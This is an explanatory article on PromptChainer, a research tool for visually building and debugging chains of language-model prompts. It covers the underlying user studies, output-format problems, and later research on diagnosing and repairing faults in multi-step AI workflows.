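# PromptChainer: a visual tool by Michael Terry and colleagues for building and debugging chains of language-model prompts

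## Why split a task into several prompts: the AI Chains study

PromptChainer is a research prototype from Google for building applications from several calls to a large language model (LLM), which is trained on a large amount of text and continues or answers the text a user gives it. The user draws the application as boxes joined by lines. Each box holds one step, often a call to the model with its own instructions, and the lines show where each step's output goes next. Wu, Jiang and colleagues presented the tool in *PromptChainer* (2022) at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

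Tongshuang Wu and Ellen Jiang contributed equally to the paper. Wu was at the University of Washington and was an intern at Google at the time. Their co-authors were Aaron Donsbach, Jeff Gray, Alejandra Molina, Michael Terry and Carrie Cai, all at Google Research.

Terry works on tools and interfaces that let people build with AI. According to his biography on MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar* page, he was an associate professor at the University of Waterloo before he joined Google, where he became co-lead of the People + AI Research (PAIR) group. By January 2025 he was at Google DeepMind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Gensors* (Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored.

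### What a single prompt can do

A prompt is the text that a person gives a language model to make it do a task. The models of 2021 worked by continuing text. Given "I went to the", for example, a model might add "coffee shop". The user therefore writes a prompt whose most plausible continuation is the answer.

There are two common ways to prompt a model. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving examples, as in "The translation of 'hello' into French is:". A few-shot prompt shows the pattern through examples. It might pair "welcome" with "bienvenue", then give "hello" and leave the French blank for the model to fill. Neither method requires retraining the model or collecting a large dataset, so prompting appealed to designers who had ideas for AI features but no machine-learning engineer to build them.

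The group had already made a tool for this simpler kind of work. *PromptMaker* (Jiang, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes an editor in which the user writes one prompt, marks the parts that will vary, and tries it on test inputs. The researchers collected the experiences of eleven practitioners at Google, eight during a three-week prototyping sprint and three front-end engineers in a workshop. People who previously could not have built a working model sketched one in minutes, and one estimated the speed-up as "Maybe four times as fast!" Participants also had trouble turning a design goal into a prompt, finding good examples for it, and telling whether a change had made it better or worse.

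In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Dixon and Terry (2023) name PromptMaker as the research behind MakerSuite, Google's product for prototyping with prompts, but they do not mention PromptChainer.

### From a prompt to a chain

Some tasks were too much for a single prompt, however well written. *AI Chains* (2021), an earlier study from the same group, traces this to three weaknesses in the models of the time.

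One weakness was poor multi-step reasoning. A model that could do each part of a task often failed when it had to do them all at once. Another was what the study calls exposure bias. A language model builds each piece of text on its own earlier output, so flaws accumulate, and a long answer tends to repeat itself or stay on one topic. The third was sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. A change of phrasing or format could make the output worse, and the more a prompt contained, the more could go wrong.

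The remedy was to split the task into a chain of several model calls, where the output of one call becomes input to another. In the study's main example, a user wants to turn a blunt paragraph of feedback on a colleague's presentations into a friendly one. The feedback names three problems, including too much text on the slides and no clear structure, and the new paragraph should offer one to three suggestions for each.

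The chain does this in three steps. The first splits the original paragraph into separate problems. The second runs once for each problem and lists suggestions for that problem alone. The third combines all the problems and suggestions into the friendly paragraph. The model therefore never has to identify problems, suggest fixes and manage its tone all at once. It also can't simply copy its suggestions about slides when it writes those about structure, because it writes each set in a separate run without seeing the others.

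To help people see what a step could be, *AI Chains* defines eight primitive operations, small jobs that each suit a single model call. They fall into three groups by what they do with the data:

- Classification checks or categorises an input, for instance to decide whether a suggestion is specific enough to act on.
- Factual query, generation and ideation draw new material out of the model: a fact, a passage of text, a list of ideas.
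- Information extraction, rewriting, splitting points and composing points rearrange material that is already there.

Each operation came with a prompt template and default settings, including temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The steps in the feedback chain are splitting, ideation and composing.

### The experiment

The group then tested whether people did better with a chain than without one. They recruited 20 employees of a large software company, including designers, linguists, data analysts and software engineers who did not work on machine learning. All had at least seen an example of language-model output, but half had never written a prompt.

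Every participant did one task twice, once with a chain and once with a single-prompt interface called Sandbox, and the researchers varied which came first. Sandbox, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-3 playground, looked much like the chaining interface but had one text box and a run button. Both interfaces used the same model, a version of Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both came with default prompts that the researchers knew worked reasonably well, so Sandbox users did not have to write a prompt from scratch. Participants worked until they were satisfied or had spent 25 minutes.

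Half of the participants had the feedback task. The other half made flashcards for a trip to Paris, with at least ten pairs of English and French sentences that were as varied as possible and suited to their own plans. The flashcard chain brainstormed types of interactions a visitor might have, listed English sentences for each type, and translated every sentence. The two tasks test different weaknesses because feedback needs several steps of reasoning, while flashcards need variety.

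Afterwards the participants rated both interfaces on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings, as *AI Chains* reports them, favoured the chain on every measure:

| What participants rated | Chain | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helped them think through the task | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Gave them control | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Was transparent about how it reached its result | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Felt collaborative | 5.7 | 4.6 |
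| Produced a result that matched the goal | 6.0 | 5.0 |

All five differences were statistically significant, though the one for collaboration only narrowly (p = .04). Such ratings are weak evidence, since people may favor the more elaborate tool, or the one the researchers seem proud of. The comparison of the finished texts is stronger evidence. Two outside raters compared each participant's two results side by side without knowing which interface had produced which. One preferred the chained result in 17 of the 20 pairs (85%), and the other in 16 (80%).

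Participants averaged 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 with Sandbox, a difference that was not significant. It could easily be due to chance, but 20 participants are too few to rule out a real difference.

In the logs, an average of 51% of Sandbox runs were plain repeats, in which the participant changed nothing and hoped for a better answer, compared with 36% of runs with the chain. Their edits also differed. Sandbox users discarded the output and tried again 45% of the time and refined it 41% of the time, while chain users discarded it 18% of the time and refined it 77% of the time.

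### Where the benefit came from

The participants' comments explain much of this shift. Nine felt more willing to intervene in a chain because changing one step would not affect the rest of the task. Four people in the flashcard task noticed that the steps called for different temperatures, so they raised the temperature for brainstorming to get surprising results and lowered it for translation to avoid them. None of the four thought to do this in Sandbox.

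One participant tried to rebuild the feedback chain by hand in Sandbox and kept adding every problem and suggestion to a single prompt. They soon became "very nervous to edit anything" and could not predict how a change would affect the rest. Another participant wrote one instruction that told the model both to translate a sentence and to produce more English sentences about Paris. The model could not follow it, so the participant wrote the English sentences by hand.

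Participants also got more out of the model when the chain laid out the steps for them. In Sandbox, four of the ten people making flashcards used the model only to translate, although the default prompts also showed them how to generate English sentences. With the chain, they used the model to generate sentences too, because the chain had a step for it. *AI Chains* aptly compares this effect to an operation manual, but the comparison complicates the result, because the researchers had designed both chains themselves. The flashcard chain gave its users a sensible plan for making varied flashcards, which was to think of situations first and sentences afterwards. Some of the gain must come from that plan rather than from passing text between calls, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

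Nine of the ten people in the feedback task used Sandbox in two stages, getting suggestions first and the paragraph afterwards, and three of the ten merged the suggestions without the model's help. For this task, the study therefore largely compared a chain managed by the software with a rougher one that people ran by hand. This makes the preference for the chained results more impressive in one way, because the alternative was a reasonable one. But it also means that the study measured the value of a good interface together with the value of splitting the task.

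Nine participants found chains more complex than the single text box, and some lost sight of the whole while they worked on the parts. This second problem seems to come from the same isolation that people praised. Someone who polishes the suggestions for one problem at a time has less reason to look at the paragraph that will combine them, and good suggestions can still add up to repetitive or oddly weighted feedback. Splitting suits tasks whose parts are fairly independent, as they were in these two tasks.

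LaMDA was roughly equal to GPT-3 in size and ability, and newer models have long since replaced both. A current model can write the friendly paragraph, or a varied set of flashcards, from one plain request. The 85% and 80% therefore describe what chaining did for models from around 2022 and shouldn't be used to estimate what it would do now. The findings about control are more likely to last because they depend less on the model's weakness. Having separate parts still helps someone who wants to fix one part of a result and keep the rest. Terry has since treated this as a design problem in its own right. In the abstract of his MIT CSAIL talk, he calls it "process alignment", meaning helping users check and, if they wish, control how an AI carries out a task.

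### Using a chain and designing one

Participants in the *AI Chains* study started with a chain someone else had built. The researchers told them not to change its structure until the end, so that their experiences would be comparable. Five were content with the chain as it was. The other 15 each suggested at least one change, and 11 got a change of their own to run.

Their changes were often good. One person making flashcards replaced the step that brainstormed types of interaction with one that wrote a journal of a day in Paris, so that the sentences would come from the events of that day. Two people in the feedback task added a classification step, one to check the paragraph's tone and the other to check whether the reader could act on a suggestion. Both thought of it only after learning that classification was an available operation.

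That detail matters to anyone who hopes non-experts will build their own chains. The participants could improve a plan when they had one to start from and a menu of possible steps. They didn't have to decide how many steps a task needed, write a prompt for each, or make the output of one fit the input of the next. If a fair share of the benefit came from the researchers' plan, the experiment left out the hardest part of the work.

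The group evidently thought that designers should learn to split tasks into parts. In February 2023, Terry spoke in San Diego about language models as a material for prototyping. The announcement in UCSD Design Lab's *Designing Human-AI Systems for Creativity and Beyond* (2023) listed this technique, called decomposition, among the design patterns he would teach. By then Wu and colleagues had distinguished using a chain from authoring one, and had built PromptChainer to find out what people need when they design the chain themselves.

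## Building a chain: connecting steps whose outputs vary

Wu and colleagues based PromptChainer's design on three months of work with two software engineers and three designers. In some sessions, the participants reflected on chains they had written without assistance. In others, they proposed chains, built them in early prototypes over several rounds, and reported what they found difficult. Their chains included one that answered messages about music, one that determined whether an incoming message was important enough to interrupt its recipient, and one that summarised long essays.

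The builders had to learn what the model could do, which was hard because the same model can classify a message, name country singers or write a horror story, but it comes with no list of functions. They also had to convert its output, because a language model returns a string of text whose form varies, while the next step may need a list, a single name or a yes or no.

Editing a prompt can make a working step stop fitting the chain. In ordinary programming, a function signature states what inputs a function takes and what kind of result it returns. A function that counts words, for example, takes a text and returns a number, and a programmer can rewrite its code freely as long as those stay the same. A prompt has no signature to fix the kind of output it returns. In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone edits a prompt and the step unintentionally starts returning a numbered list instead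 of a short phrase. The next step can't use the list, so the whole chain breaks.

This limits the freedom that participants in the earlier study felt to change one step at a time, because the other steps may no longer fit the one that changed. The formative work also found cascading errors, in which a fault in one step spoils the steps after it. PromptChainer has separate debugging tools for those.

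### The Chain View and the Node View

The builder starts in the Chain View, a canvas on the left of the screen. Each box, called a node, has named inputs and outputs, and the builder connects an output of one node to an input of another. A node also shows a preview of its data and an icon showing whether it contains an error. The designers drew on other tools that work this way, including the 3D graphics program Maya and the visual programming tool Node-RED.

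Selecting a node opens it in the Node View on the right, where the builder writes and tests that step. If the node calls the model, the builder writes a prompt with a placeholder for each piece of incoming data. A placeholder is a word in double square brackets, such as user. PromptChainer detects it and gives the node an input called "user". When the chain runs, the text that arrives at this input replaces the placeholder.

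Wu and colleagues show this with a node that decides whether a message is about music. Its prompt contains four labeled sample messages, such as "Play some music I like" (about music) and "Good weather!" (not about music). The placeholder comes fifth, without a label, and the model supplies one.

If the builder later renames the placeholder "sentence", PromptChainer renames the node's input to match, so the canvas never shows an input that the prompt no longer contains. For nodes that run code, PromptChainer similarly takes the input names from the JavaScript function's signature.

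### Node types and the example gallery

PromptChainer has eight types of node in three groups. Model nodes call the language model. Helper nodes reshape or check data between calls, usually with ordinary code. Communication nodes exchange data with people or outside services. The last column of the table shows where each type appears in the music chatbot, the worked example that Wu and colleagues adapted from a chain by one of the five builders.

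| Group | Node type | What it does | Use in the music chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Generic | Passes on the model's output as it is | Lists artists, picks out names, writes small talk |
| Model | Classifier | Uses the model's output to filter inputs or choose a branch | Sorts messages by topic and purpose |
| Helper | Evaluation | Filters or ranks outputs by a criterion such as politeness | Screens replies for toxicity |
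| Helper | Processing | Runs ready-made code for common conversions | Splits a numbered list |
| Helper | Generic JavaScript | Runs code that the user writes | Formats text for the song search |
| Communication | Data input | Brings data into the chain | Takes in the message |
| Communication | User action | Lets a person edit data partway through | None |
| Communication | API call | Calls an outside service | Searches YouTube |

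PromptChainer has a gallery of small chains and parts of chains that builders can copy and adapt. The gallery also gives newcomers an idea of what the model is good for, much as the menu of operations did in the *AI Chains* experiment.

The examples also steer people towards prompts whose output the ready-made helpers can process. In one gallery example, the model responds to a request for ideas with a numbered list, which a helper called "Split by number" turns into separate items. Someone who copies the example and changes only its subject can connect the prompt to the helper without writing code.

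### The music chatbot, step by step

The chatbot has three branches, and a classifier at the start decides whether the incoming message is about music. If it isn't, a model node writes a conversational reply. The example reply to "Hey! what up?" is "I'm chillin', what can I do for you?" Replies can also be offensive, such as "You also suck!" in response to "You suck!", so the next node filters those out. It is a ready-made toxicity classifier from TensorFlow.js, a library for running machine learning in JavaScript. Wu and colleagues don't say what the chatbot sends when a reply is filtered out.

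A message about music goes to a second classifier, which separates questions from requests for songs. "Who are some Country artists?" is a question, so it goes to a model node adapted from the gallery's idea-listing example. The model writes a numbered list of artists as one piece of text. "Split by number" then cuts the text at the numbers into a list containing Garth Brooks, George Strait and Dolly Parton.

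"Play music by the Beatles" takes the remaining branch. A model node extracts the artist's name, an API call searches YouTube for songs, and custom code formats the reply, which names the Beatles and lists three of their songs.

Only five of the ten nodes call the language model, and no message passes through more than three of those. The other nodes take in the message, convert text, contact YouTube or check a reply. Much of the builder's work is therefore in connecting the steps. For example, the chain must use the classifier's text label to pick a branch, and it must extract a name from the model's output for the YouTube search.

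### What PromptChainer added to AI Chains

The group's earlier tool, *AI Chains*, was also a visual editor for chains and already had some of these features. It showed a chain as a flow chart, with a panel beside it for working on each step. Users could edit prompts and intermediate results, and could add, remove and rewire steps after switching to an editing mode.

Every step in *AI Chains* was a call to the language model. A chain could translate a sentence or brainstorm suggestions, but it couldn't search YouTube or run a few lines of the user's own code. PromptChainer added steps for both. It also let users start from an empty canvas with their own prompts, whereas participants in the earlier experiment had started from a finished chain. And it added a breakpoint, which pauses a run so that the user can inspect or edit the data before it moves on.

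PromptChainer gives users more freedom than *AI Chains* did, but also more ways to make mistakes. In *AI Chains*, each of the eight primitive operations came with a set output type and the code to produce it. The output type for ideation was a list, so the tool automatically split the numbered rows into items. In PromptChainer, users can write any prompt, but they put the conversion in a separate node. They can see and change the conversion, but they can also forget to add it, or edit the prompt so that the two no longer match.

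The older arrangement didn't guarantee the format of an output either, since its code could split a numbered list only if the model had written one. Still, each step at least had a declared output type, which is part of what a function signature specifies.

### Fixed names for inputs, no fixed type for outputs

Wu and colleagues present automatic renaming of inputs as their answer to unstable signatures. It prevents a builder who rewords a prompt from accidentally leaving a line attached to an input that no longer exists. But it doesn't catch changes in a step's output, including their own example of instability, in which a step began to return a numbered list instead of a short phrase. After such an edit, the names still match and the lines still connect, so the chain looks intact even though it passes on the wrong kind of text.

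The effect depends on the next node. If it runs code, the code may fail, and the builder may notice. If it calls the model, the list replaces the placeholder in the next prompt, which can hold any text, and the model continues from there. The error icon might appear in some of these cases, though Wu and colleagues don't explain what triggers it. They also don't describe a setting that would require a step to return a short phrase, or a check that it did.

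The gallery, which the paper calls a "soft nudge" towards compatible prompts, helps only in part. It works as long as people keep the format of the example they copied, but they may not, because they copied it in order to change it. A careful builder could add a JavaScript node to test the format of each output, but only if they could write JavaScript and already suspected that the format would vary. Many of the designers PromptChainer was meant for would have met neither condition.

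### Fixing the output format

Terry and Cai later returned to the problem of variable outputs with other colleagues at Google. For *We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they surveyed 51 professionals at one large technology company in the autumn of 2023. All used an internal platform for prototyping with prompts, and more than half were software engineers. They asked each respondent for three situations in which constraining a model's output would help, and the answers yielded 134 distinct use cases.

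Many of these use cases would be familiar to anyone who had built a chain. About 26% required a particular format or template, such as a bulleted list. Another 24% required the model to choose from a fixed set of options, as a classifier node does. About 16% required valid JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs, often with particular fields. Some use cases fell into more than one category. People who wanted a one-word label complained that the model added an explanation, which could cause errors in the code that read the answer.

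To get the format right, respondents tested prompt after prompt, requested several responses and searched them for a valid one, and wrote what one called "ad-hoc plumbing code" to clean up the rest. Some said worked examples in the prompt did "fairly well", but they still wanted a guaranteed format. One reason was that companies keep moving to newer models, and a prompt tuned to produce a format on one model may need retuning on the next.

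The survey can't show how common the need is, because it asked specifically for cases where constraints would be useful, but it is better evidence of which constraints people want and how they would like to set them. Respondents preferred buttons and menus to instructions in the prompt for formats and other hard requirements, and ordinary language for matters like tone. One thought that choosing "boolean" from a menu was more likely to be "honoured" than typing a request for a yes or no. The preference for menus suits a visual editor, where output type could be another setting on a node.

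Liu and colleagues built a prototype along these lines, called ConstraintMaker. The user writes a prompt and separately picks a format, such as a list, a multiple choice or a JSON object with certain fields. The tool turns the choice into a regular expression, a pattern that describes the permitted text. The software then uses constrained decoding, which allows the model to write only continuations that still fit the pattern. With a suitable pattern, a step that should return one of three labels can return nothing else, however the user rewrites the prompt. Five experts tried the prototype in informal sessions and liked specifying the format separately from the task, partly because they could reuse a format with other prompts.

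Other developers had reached the same point by trial and error. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) describes how LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, first added parsers that extract lists and other structures from a model's text. These parsers could not guarantee that the text had the right structure, so LangChain added others that retry or repair a bad output. By late 2024, constrained decoding was widely available from commercial vendors and in open-source software.

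*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that structured outputs can hurt a model's performance, and it proposes a method for making them more reliable. The risk is probably worth taking for a classifier that returns one of three labels, but a step that has to reason at length needs more care.

### What people build now

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines how people put such steps together in a much larger sample of 6,003 public workflows from n8n, an open-source visual workflow builder with a canvas much like PromptChainer's.

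The workflows are shaped more like the music chatbot than a simple sequence. Only 23.27% were strictly linear, and the others had branches, loops or several separate parts. The most common arrangement around a model call, at 27.11%, was a logic node immediately before and after it. Logic nodes handle branching, custom code and the reshaping of data. Workflows clearly still need helper nodes, even with models newer than those of 2022.

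n8n also lets users attach an output parser to a model, so that the step returns data in a defined structure. Tang and colleagues counted 8,849 configurations of AI components, which they call agent compositions. An agent, in the usual sense, is a model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools in a loop, but many of these configurations were much simpler. A chat model alone made up 37.12%, and a chat model with an output parser made up 20.48%. Another 4.75% combined a chat model, a parser and a tool. So roughly a quarter of the configurations had the kind of output control that PromptChainer lacked, and it was still an optional extra.

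Error handling was rarer. Of the 6,003 workflows, 1,829 had some, and only 684, about 11%, had error handling that the researchers could trace to a model's output. They followed the connections backwards from each error-handling setting and counted it only if they reached a model before a tool or another error handler. This strict test may miss some cases. Most of the error handling they found was local settings, such as retrying a step or continuing after an error. Those settings help when a step crashes, but a model call can run without error and still return text that the next step can't use.

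The 11% is not a reliable estimate for working systems. Public workflows are often tutorials or templates, and the people who write them have good reason to leave out the dull parts. Companies also keep many of their production workflows private. The files record how people designed a workflow but don't include what happened when it ran.

One of the public workflows shows how much checking a careful author may add. It reads invoices that people upload to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and uses Anthropic's Claude to extract details such as the vendor and the amount due. A code node then strips stray formatting from the reply, finds the JSON and puts the numbers into a standard form. Later nodes look for duplicates and compare the invoice with existing records in a database. As Tang and colleagues point out, none of these checks fully compares the extracted details with the original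 invoice, so a correctly formatted amount can still be wrong. When a case is ambiguous, the workflow messages a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it.

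## Debugging a chain: finding the step that went wrong

If the invoice workflow reads the wrong amount from a bill, the result will be wrong even if every later node works correctly. This is a cascading error, the third difficulty that Wu and colleagues found in their work with the five builders. They attribute it to the model being a black box, since a builder can read a step's output but can't see why the model produced it.

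The term "cascade error" is easy to use too loosely, since any early mistake in a failed run looks like a possible cause. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long data analyses, defines it more strictly. A step counts as a cascade error only if it used a wrong earlier result, made no obvious new mistake, and would probably give a right or nearly right answer if the earlier result were corrected. The last condition is the useful one for a builder, who can test it.

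### Why small faults add up

Suppose a chain has five steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chain succeeds only when all five steps do, so its success rate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Improving one step to 98% raises this to about 64%. Even a perfect step would raise it to only 66%, because the other four would still fail as often as before.

The gain from improving a step is much larger when that step is far worse than the rest. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and a fifth succeeds 50% of the time, the whole chain works about 33% of the time. Raising the fifth step to 90% raises the chain's success rate to 59%. It therefore helps to find the weak step before trying to improve any of them.

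Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply the same formula to longer runs. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance of a run with no errors falls below one half at 69 steps. They treat this only as a baseline, because errors are often related and a run can recover from some of them.

The true figure can be higher or lower if errors at different steps are related. The chain works on 90% of messages if the same 10% confuse all five steps, but on only half if each step fails on a different 10%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also describes self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. A step in a chain is less exposed to this because it receives only the text that its placeholders bring in.

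Later steps may also repair a fault. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged individual steps in more than 100 workflows and measured how much worse the final result became. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle steps did the least, because later steps could often correct them. Steps that combined several inputs were especially vulnerable.

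Repair is much harder when nothing signals a fault. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted faults in a chain of dependent calculations that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through. When a tool failed openly, the model did the calculation itself and every run recovered. When the fault was silent, such as corrupted context, no run recovered, the error spread to every later step, and retrying reproduced it. Some of this follows from the design, since a calculation that starts from a wrong number usually gives a wrong result. But many chains have the same weakness, and a builder can't count on a second run to fix the error.

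Long chains can still work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps, then checks for errors and votes among several answers at each step. For this to work, the model must be likely to produce a correct answer at each step, and no wrong answer can be more likely. The method therefore suits a classifier better than a step that writes small talk, where many different answers would do.

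### Three ways to look for a fault

PromptChainer has three debugging tools that can be used together as a procedure. Suppose someone asks the music chatbot "Who are some Country artists?" and it returns three names as a single item instead of a list.

The builder starts by running the whole chain. PromptChainer logs the output of every node, so the builder can read from the incoming message onward and stop at the first output that looks wrong. In this case both classifiers chose the right label, but the next node listed the artists in an ordinary sentence, so "Split by number" found no numbers and passed the sentence on unsplit.

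The log shows where this run first went visibly wrong, but not how often that happens, because the same prompt may produce a numbered list next time. It also won't reveal an output that looks fine but is false. If the model had listed a jazz singer among the country artists, only a reader who knew the singer would notice.

Next, the builder opens the suspect node and tests it alone in its testing block, using examples that don't depend on the rest of the chain. If the node returns a sentence instead of a list for several genres, its prompt needs work. If it returns a list every time, the problem may be in the text it received from the chain, or the node may fail only occasionally. A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the chain may send the node inputs that the builder didn't think to test.

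The builder can then set a breakpoint after the artist node, retype its sentence as a numbered list, and let the rest of the chain continue from there. If the reply is right, the later steps work when they receive what they expect, at least on this message. If the reply is still wrong, a later step also has a fault. The builder has now tested the condition from *LongDS-Bench* by hand.

A successful correction doesn't prove that the paused node caused the failure. Correcting the output of "Split by number" would also have fixed the reply, although that node did what its code specified. To find the source, the builder has to look for the earliest step where a correction works. The edit also fixes only one run, so the builder still needs a prompt or code that will produce the right text without manual correction.

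Users of *AI Chains* could already edit intermediate results, and current visual tools allow similar edits. Dify, a platform for building workflows, has an inspector where users can change a node's output and then run only the nodes after it. In the example from its documentation, the user edits a database query that the model wrote and reruns just the database node.

Google added related features to Opal, its no-code builder for small AI apps, about two months after launching it in July 2025. According to Google's *Expanding access to Opal, our no-code AI mini-app builder*, users can run a workflow step by step and see each error at the step where it occurred. This helps a lot when a step crashes, but less when it returns the wrong text without an error.

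### What the participants did

Wu and colleagues watched four people at Google build and debug their own chains. All four began by running the finished chain from end to end. They then usually attributed a failure to a particular model node and worked on that node. One of them, P1, found it "easy to pinpoint unexpected outputs from the data preview".

P1 also valued breakpoints for debugging one node without taking the chain apart. P3 relied on the testing block for a node that wrote descriptions, because earlier nodes sent that node many inputs and running it on all of them would have been expensive.

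Most participants substantially revised their prompts during the session, even though they had worked on them beforehand. Wu and colleagues suspect that seeing the nodes interact changed how people understood each node and what they expected from it.

The logs became harder to follow when a step returned several items. In P1's chain, one node extracted a list of possible names from each message and passed the names to a classifier. It was unclear how those names related to the original input. Wu and colleagues suggest letting users run a selected group of nodes, and drawing the path from the original input to the final output.

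One participant, P4, built a chain that outlined a story and then wrote a paragraph for each point. P4 wanted the story to close with "The End", so they changed the outline step to add those words as the last point. The paragraph step then expanded that point like any other, producing a paragraph that repeated "The End The End The End."

P4 removed the line from the outline again. With some help from the study's facilitator, they used a JavaScript node at the end of the chain to append the words to the finished story.

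Testing each step alone on ordinary examples would probably have missed this. The outline step produced what P4 wanted, and the paragraph step worked poorly only on a point that contained nothing to expand. Deleting the last point at a breakpoint could have confirmed that it caused the repetition, but would also have removed the ending P4 wanted.

A fixed phrase doesn't need a language model, so the solution was to handle it with a line of code. PromptChainer had a node for such code, but nothing in its debugging tools pointed P4 towards it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the tool can help users discover errors, but that helping them find a different solution needs more research.

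### Where failures start in newer workflows

Four people are too few to show how often a fault surfaces far from its source. In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied AgentFail, a dataset of 307 failures from ten workflows on two visual platforms, Dify and Coze. The workflows were for tasks such as planning trips, repairing programs and answering questions about products. Most of the failures came from the researchers' own test runs, and 14 from cases that users had shared publicly.

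Three annotators looked for the earliest step in each failed workflow where correcting a wrong action would have made the workflow succeed. In 32% of cases, the failure appeared at a different step. In more than 10% of cases, the faulty step and the step where the failure appeared were separated by over 40% of the workflow's length. Of the faults that began in logic and control nodes, 45% surfaced at a different step. The step where a failure appears is still a sensible place to start, since it was the faulty one in about two-thirds of cases.

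Ma and colleagues also tried to find the faulty step automatically. When a model analysed only the log and the workflow's configuration, it identified the faulty step 46.3% of the time. They then added a second stage, in which software replaced a suspect step's output with a corrected one and reran the workflow. The software chose the earliest step whose correction led to success, and accuracy rose to 65.8%.

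Ma and colleagues' second stage uses the same logic as a breakpoint edit in PromptChainer, which they didn't test. It changes one output, leaves the earlier steps alone, and checks whether the result is now correct. The improvement is a good reason to let people intervene in a run as well as read its log. The gain may not be the same size for people working by hand, because they have to know what the correct output would be. Some of the gain was also to be expected, because the annotators had used almost the same test to define the faulty step.

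Automatic diagnosis gets harder as runs get longer. *DeFA* (2026) reports a method that finds the exact faulty step in 52.7% of cases on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. On the longest runs, which have 33 to 130 steps, this falls to 17.2%. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which contains 1,140 long failed runs, the best method finds the exact step 24.1% of the time. PromptChainer's users had far fewer steps to check, since their chains averaged 5.5 nodes.

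The logs of failed runs often contain a clue. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed agent runs and found that 72% held evidence against the error before the failure surfaced, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The researchers used Claude to annotate the runs and did not have humans check its agreement with other annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, the finding supports reading the whole log, including the steps that seem to have gone well.

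### From the faulty step to a repair

Finding the faulty step does not explain why it failed. In AgentFail, the most common causes were limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly designed prompts. Faults in the workflow's structure were less common, and most involved missing input checks or badly chosen connections between nodes. Platform problems, such as network trouble, were the rarest.

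Ma and colleagues asked a model to identify the cause of each failure. With no guidance it was right 9.6% of the time, and telling it which step was faulty raised this only to 22.8%. A list of possible causes alone raised accuracy to 27.4%, and the list and the faulty step together raised it to 45.6%. P4 had a similar problem, because after tracing the repeated words to the outline, P4 still had to work out what to do about them.

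The researchers then had a team of AI agents attempt repairs, and reran the repaired workflows on inputs that had previously passed:

| What the repair agents knew | Failures repaired | Previously passing inputs that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the faulty step nor the cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| The faulty step | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| The faulty step and the cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

The last column shows that repairs made without a diagnosis broke roughly one in seven of the cases that had worked before. A builder who changes a prompt by hand to fix one message should therefore rerun the messages that already worked. PromptChainer's full run makes this possible, but Wu and colleagues don't describe a way to save a set of test messages and rerun them after each edit.

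The agents could often fix formatting and encoding errors without any diagnosis, but they were much less successful at repairing poor prompts when they didn't know the cause. Structural faults generally took more attempts to fix and had lower success rates, with missing input checks as the main exception. To fix "The End", P4 had to make a structural change, moving a job from one node to another.

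### Testing the parts separately in Gensors

Terry and Cai later worked with Liu and others on *Gensors*, a tool for making camera sensors from plain-language questions. A sensor for a messy desk might check how many objects are on the desk and whether any are unrelated to work. The parts of this system are easier to isolate because the model answers each question, or criterion, separately. Another model call then combines the answers into a verdict, or the user can set a simple rule, such as requiring every criterion to pass.

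Twelve participants each built one sensor with Gensors and another by editing a single prompt. In Gensors, one participant, P6, switched off everything except the object count. The model had counted more than eight objects and still didn't classify the desk as cluttered, so P6 added "More than 4 objects is clutter". He then edited the criterion about non-work items to ignore his mug and flower vase. Once both worked, he switched them on together and checked the whole sensor.

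People who used the single prompt found this kind of test hard. One of them wanted to find out whether the model was checking for objects that might fall on a toddler. They moved things around the room and asked for longer explanations, but never got a clear answer.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their control over the sensor significantly higher with Gensors (6.26) than with the single prompt (4.5). They also rated their ability to test the sensor higher with Gensors (6.25 against 4.95), but with only 12 people that difference was not significant.

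Gensors avoids much of the difficulty of debugging a chain because its criteria run side by side and none receives another's output. A mistake in one criterion can make the verdict wrong, but it can't affect the other criteria. P4's paragraph step used the outline as input, so a mistake in the outline could affect that step too.

But separate criteria didn't make the model consistent. With either tool, a sensor might switch between "cluttered" and "uncluttered" while the desk stayed the same. Three participants thought this meant their instructions needed work. One of them looked at several runs together, so that three "cluttered" results out of five gave her a rough idea of which answer the model tended to give.

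## Judging the result: what four users built and when a visual editor helps

A chain can run without errors and still be a poor way to do the job. One prompt might have been enough, or a short program might have been easier to maintain. PromptChainer's evidence on this comes from the four people at Google whom Wu and colleagues watched debug chains.

### The four-person study

Three of the four users were designers and one was a developer. The researchers personally invited them from different product teams to get a range of interests. P1 and P2 had written prompts before, P3 had seen some demonstrations of language models, and P4 was less familiar with prompting.

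Each participant spent half an hour preparing. They watched a ten-minute tutorial, chose a task they thought would need several model calls, and drafted a prompt for each call. Then, in an hour-long session, they loaded these prompts into PromptChainer and built the chain while thinking aloud. The researchers also asked them to point out any weaknesses in the chain and to modify it.

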